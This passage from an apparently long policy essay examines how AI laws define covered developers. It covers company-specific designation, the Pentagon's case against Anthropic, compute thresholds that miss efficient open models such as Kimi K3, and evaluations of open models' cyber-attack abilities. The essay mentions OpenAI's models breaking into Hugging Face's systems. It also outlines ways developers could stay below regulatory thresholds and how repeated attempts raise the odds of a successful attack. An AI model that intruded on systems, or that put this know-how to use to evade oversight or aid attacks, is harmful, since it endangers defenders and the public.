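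These rulings suggest that Congress could impose safety duties on an AI developer by name if it wrote them to prevent future harm. A statute that required OpenAI to secure its test environments would probably survive a court challenge, but one that declared OpenAI negligent over the Hugging Face intrusion and fined it would be much more like New York's law.

### Two routes into the TikTok law

Congress also knew that another app could take TikTok's place, so the law named ByteDance and TikTok but let the president designate other apps that had more than a million monthly users and belonged to companies controlled by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Before designating an app, the president must give public notice and, at least 30 days ahead, send Congress a public report on the danger. TikTok received neither protection because Congress had named it in the law itself.

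This design addresses a common objection to lists of names, that they go out of date. An AI law could likewise name the current leaders and let an official add others, but the official would need a test for adding them. The test in the TikTok law depends on who controls a company, which officials can usually establish from documents. Whether a company is dangerous is much harder to establish, as the Council found with MetLife.

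Naming one company also didn't guarantee that the deadline would hold. The 270 days ran out on January 19, 2025, and the law allowed a single extension of up to 90 days. President Trump, who took office the next day, repeatedly ordered officials not to enforce the law. ByteDance transferred control of the American business to a joint venture in January 2026, a year late. The law also let the president decide whether a sale had ended Chinese control, so its most important requirement depended on his judgment. Enforcing a law that covers one company can easily become a negotiation between that company and the president.

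### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

The US government has used a form of designation against a frontier AI developer, though not to make its models safer. Anthropic had sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might endanger national security.

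Anthropic challenged the government in two courts and got opposite results. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation two to one. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk.

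That reasoning is in tension with AI safety laws, which are generally meant to keep developers in control of their models. California's vetoed SB 1047, for example, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down. A developer with that control can also interfere with a customer, and a military has good reason to worry about a supplier that could disable a system during a conflict. But the Pentagon could have addressed that worry by buying from someone else. The designation went further by marking Anthropic as a danger during a dispute over what the company would allow.

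An official who can designate a single developer on safety grounds could misuse that power in much the same way. A compute threshold is harder to use against one company, because it covers that company's rivals too. The financial Council's procedures would also have offered some protection, since the Council must hold a hearing on request, vote by a two-thirds majority and review each designation every year. Those safeguards are part of the reason MetLife's designation took 17 months.

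On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

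## Capable models below the thresholds: DeepSeek and its successors

A compute threshold is harder to use to target one company than a designation is, but it can miss a company that builds a capable model with relatively little compute. Around the start of 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released V3 and R1, which competed with the leading American models although both were well below the European and American thresholds. Both were also open-weight models, so anyone can download, change and run them.

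### DeepSeek in 2025

DeepSeek published enough about V3 for outsiders to estimate its training compute. The model uses about 37 billion parameters for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. Multiplying the two numbers by six gives:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek trained V3 with about a third of the computing operations in the EU's threshold of 10^25, and about a thirtieth of the 10^26 in the US state laws. It then made R1 by training V3 to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes R1 as a rival to OpenAI's o1, the best-known reasoning model of the time, at a thirtieth of the cost. *How far behind are open models*, a comparison based on 17 benchmarks, finds that the gap between open and closed models was smallest around R1's release. DeepSeek's models still trailed the best American ones in a 2025 evaluation published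 by NIST.

Epoch AI also combines many benchmarks into a single capability score. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 differ by about eight points on this scale. The table compares some of these scores with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute.

| Model and release date | Training compute (FLOP) | Score | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126.0 | Yes | No |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 142.0 | Yes | No |
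| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 4.0 × 10^24 | 142.2 | No | No |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 (speculative) | 147.4 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 (speculative) | 150.0 | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146.5 | No | No |
| Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.2 | No | No |

GPT-4 is by far the weakest model in the table, yet it is above the EU's threshold. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is below that threshold, but it scored 22 points higher than GPT-4 with just over a quarter of the compute. If the speculative estimates are right, Grok 4 is above the US threshold and GPT-5 is below it, even though GPT-5 scored slightly higher with much less compute. OpenAI could still count as a frontier developer because of another model.

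The comparison favors the newer models because training methods keep improving. When Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 153.7. DeepSeek and Moonshot trailed the leaders by some months while using a fraction of the compute.

### The best open models of late 2026

Moonshot's models have since grown. The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) reports 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens, or about 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, uses 104.2 billion parameters per token, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. At that size, it would cross the EU's threshold after about 16 trillion tokens, barely more than K2 used. Crossing the US threshold would take about 160 trillion tokens, which is about half of the world's entire stock of text by an estimate cited in Caputo's *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining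 Frontier* (2025). K3 is therefore probably between the two thresholds, although the formula leaves out some of the compute for later training.

DeepSeek V4 Pro, from April 2026, uses only 49 billion parameters per token. It would cross the EU's threshold after training on about 34 trillion tokens, so it could be on either side.

In October, Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has the same base as K3 but was trained with much more reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reports that it beat every other open model, as well as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The weights are now available for download on Hugging Face (Moonshot AI, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*).

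If K3's training compute is above 10^25 FLOP and Moonshot offers the model in the EU, Moonshot must notify the Commission and meet the duties for systemic-risk models. It probably has no duties under the US state laws and would have none under the FRONTIER Act. Those laws apply the compute test first, so Moonshot's and DeepSeek's revenue and spending matter only if they train a model with more compute. Alibaba would easily pass every revenue test, but Epoch AI's speculative estimate for its September 2025 model, Qwen3-Max, is 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Unless Alibaba has since trained a model with about seven times as much compute, it resembles Dogwood, the invented company with huge revenue and no duties.

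China's filing rules cover these companies' public chatbots, but the tests mostly concern political content. Lowering the US thresholds might not help much either, since a state attorney general would struggle to collect a fine from a Chinese company with no US assets.

### How far behind the leaders they are

Most estimates put the best open models four to ten months behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI found that the lag averaged four months from January to May 2026, and Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) puts it at 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. *How far behind are open models* gives four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones.

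The choice of tests matters just as much for individual models. CAISI judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the frontier, while DeepSeek's published results suggested two months. The longer estimates are probably closer to the truth, because a developer can choose tests that suit its model and public test questions may end up in the training data.

In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared open and closed models on cyber tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts open models four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months in October.

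Kimi K3 came close to the leading model on the Artificial Analysis index but lagged well behind the best models in cyber tests. It scored 57 on the index, against 60 for the leader, Claude Fable 5, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models reached 28.5. On 41 real flaws in browser software, the best models took full control of the target about 20 times and K3 never did.

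Its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this. Moonshot was more careful with the next version. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how the company measured the model's ability to write working exploits and reduced it before releasing the weights. No US law required this, and Moonshot could skip it for its next release.

### Why capability and training compute diverge

Better algorithms let a developer get the same ability from less compute. One change in K3's design matched the performance of a standard model with 20% less training compute. That change alone could cut a model's training compute from 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to 9.6 × 10^24, just under the EU's threshold. According to Moonshot's data, K3's full design is about 2.5 times as efficient as K2's, so 4 × 10^24 FLOP would now achieve roughly what required 10^25 one generation earlier.

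A developer can also train a model on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. The new model gains some of the stronger model's ability, but a threshold generally counts only the compute used for the new model's own training. Maldonado notes in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that New York's RAISE Act originally covered distilled models, until the March 2026 amendments replaced that wording with California's.

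The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why K3 is so much weaker at hacking than at other tasks. This would make sense if the leading models refuse the most dangerous requests, because a model that learns from their answers would have few examples to copy.

The remaining cause is extra computation when people use the model. A model can reason for longer, and it can also try a problem many times and keep the best result. K3 completed the simulated network attack in one of its ten attempts. If each further attempt independently had the same 10% chance of success, 20 more would have an 88% chance of producing at least one success. Repetition works well for hacking because it is obvious when an attack has succeeded. It is also cheap, since AISI estimated that one such run costs $46 with GLM-5.2, another Chinese open model.

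Ansari (2026) argues in *Beyond Training* that a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training when a model answers in one pass might need only 10^24 if the model can do enough computation when it is used. None of the main compute thresholds counts that computation. Caputo warned in early 2025 that laws tied to the scale of training would become less effective as companies turned to reasoning, and that more companies might then reach the frontier. A developer could also deliberately use any of these methods to stay below a threshold.

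### A protein model outside the definition

The EU's rules can miss a model because of what it produces or how much compute it used. ESM3 is a biology model that takes part of a protein's sequence, structure or function and predicts the rest, which lets scientists design new proteins. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* that the Commission should give it that designation. They divide a biological attack into seven steps and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier, including design and weaponization. They admit that these ratings are subjective and cite other researchers who think today's biological tools are unlikely to add much to the real risk.

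Qureshi and colleagues want the Commission to designate ESM3. Annex XIII supports their case, because it lists biological sequences among the kinds of input and output that the Commission should consider. But the Commission can designate only general-purpose models. Its guidelines apply that label to models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP that can generate language, and they exclude models built for "physical systems". Qureshi and colleagues want the Commission to interpret "generality" more broadly and revise the guidelines. Legislators could instead amend the Act so that a dangerous model need not be general-purpose to be designated, which would be more robust but slower.

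Their argument is weakest for the version they focus on, the smallest, which anyone can download. They give its training compute as 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, but a model with 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion training tokens should need only about 6.5 × 10^21. The larger figure probably belongs to the version with 98 billion parameters, which people can use only through the developer's filtered service. If so, the downloadable version falls short of even the 10^23 criterion. Biden's 2023 order, which set a special threshold of 10^23 for biological models, would have covered the largest version but not the open one.

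### Ways to close the gap

A rule could include Moonshot and still be narrow. A law covering only the ten developers with the most capable models would apply to about as many developers as SB 53 does, probably including Moonshot. The compute threshold excludes Moonshot, so the obvious remedy is to measure capability directly. Maldonado wants Congress to have CAISI write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly.

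However, a company couldn't work out its status before training, as it can with a compute threshold, and the result would depend on the test. DeepSeek V4 Pro might be two months behind the leaders on one test and eight on another, and K3 might qualify on general ability but not on hacking. A company with a lot at stake would dispute the choice of test, much as MetLife disputed the Council's predictions.

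Another option is a threshold that moves with the frontier. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art, which would include the best open models today. But this definition would stop covering some models that are still dangerous. A model that first matched Anthropic's Mythos in May 2027 could do the same damage as Mythos, but it would fall outside the definition because it would be 13 months behind.

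Raising a compute threshold would widen this gap, because efficient models would fall further below it. The pressure to raise it will grow as more models exceed it. Maldonado cites an Epoch AI projection that more than 200 notable models will have passed 10^26 FLOP by 2030, up from about 30 in 2027. A higher threshold would exempt most of those models' developers, but it still wouldn't cover future efficient models like DeepSeek's.

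The Commission can already designate models below its threshold, but if designation took nearly 14 months, as it did for iPadOS, the duties would come too late. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, K2.6, K3 and K3.1 Pro in about nine months. The Commission also can't recall an open model by designating it, since people keep the copies they have downloaded. Designation would be more useful for controlling how a company releases its next model.

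Light duties for a wider group would avoid some of these problems. A government could require any developer that trains a model with more than, say, 10^24 FLOP to give notice before release, run a short set of tests for dangerous abilities and report serious incidents. Brundage and colleagues suggest something similar for audits, with a basic level for frontier developers in general and a more thorough one for the companies closest to the state of the art. The basic duties would cost little, but if a test result were worrying, an expert would still have to investigate it and an official would need the power to delay the release.

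Stricter rules for open models have another drawback, because defenders use these models too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke in.

Governments could also regulate the use of models instead of their training. Ansari rates 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict that use and finds that 15 rely on technology already in commercial use. They work mainly when the company running the model cooperates, so they offer little protection once someone runs a downloaded model on their own computers.

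### How much warning a narrow rule buys

Supporters of narrow rules can reply that the largest developers reach dangerous capabilities first, so detailed duties for those few companies give everyone else early warning, even if the rules never apply to the companies that follow. AISI similarly describes this lead as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare.

The measured lag supports this argument, but it gives only a few months' warning. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, so a lag of four to seven months would put an open equivalent between August and November. Kimi K3 was still well short of Mythos in July. By mid-October, the open model GLM-5.3 was scoring about as well as the closed frontier had six or seven months earlier. Mythos appeared around that time, so it is unclear whether an open model has caught up with it. AISI cautions that its results don't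 predict whether open models will repeat the jump that Mythos made. But GLM-5.3 is already dangerous. Epoch AI found that it could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each.

A few months may be enough to repair important software but would help much less against a biological weapon, because vaccines and protective equipment take longer to develop and distribute. The cyber results are also weak evidence about the lag in biology. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocks fewer sensitive biological questions than American models, and anyone who runs it privately can get around its safeguards.

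The value of a detailed duty therefore depends partly on its timetable. An incident report due within 72 hours and a safety report due on the day of release both leave most of the warning period intact. A yearly audit in Illinois could finish after an open model has caught up with the one the auditor examined. California's summaries of risks from internal use could give the earliest warning, because they can cover unreleased models, but they are confidential, so a hospital that needs to secure its computers won't see them.
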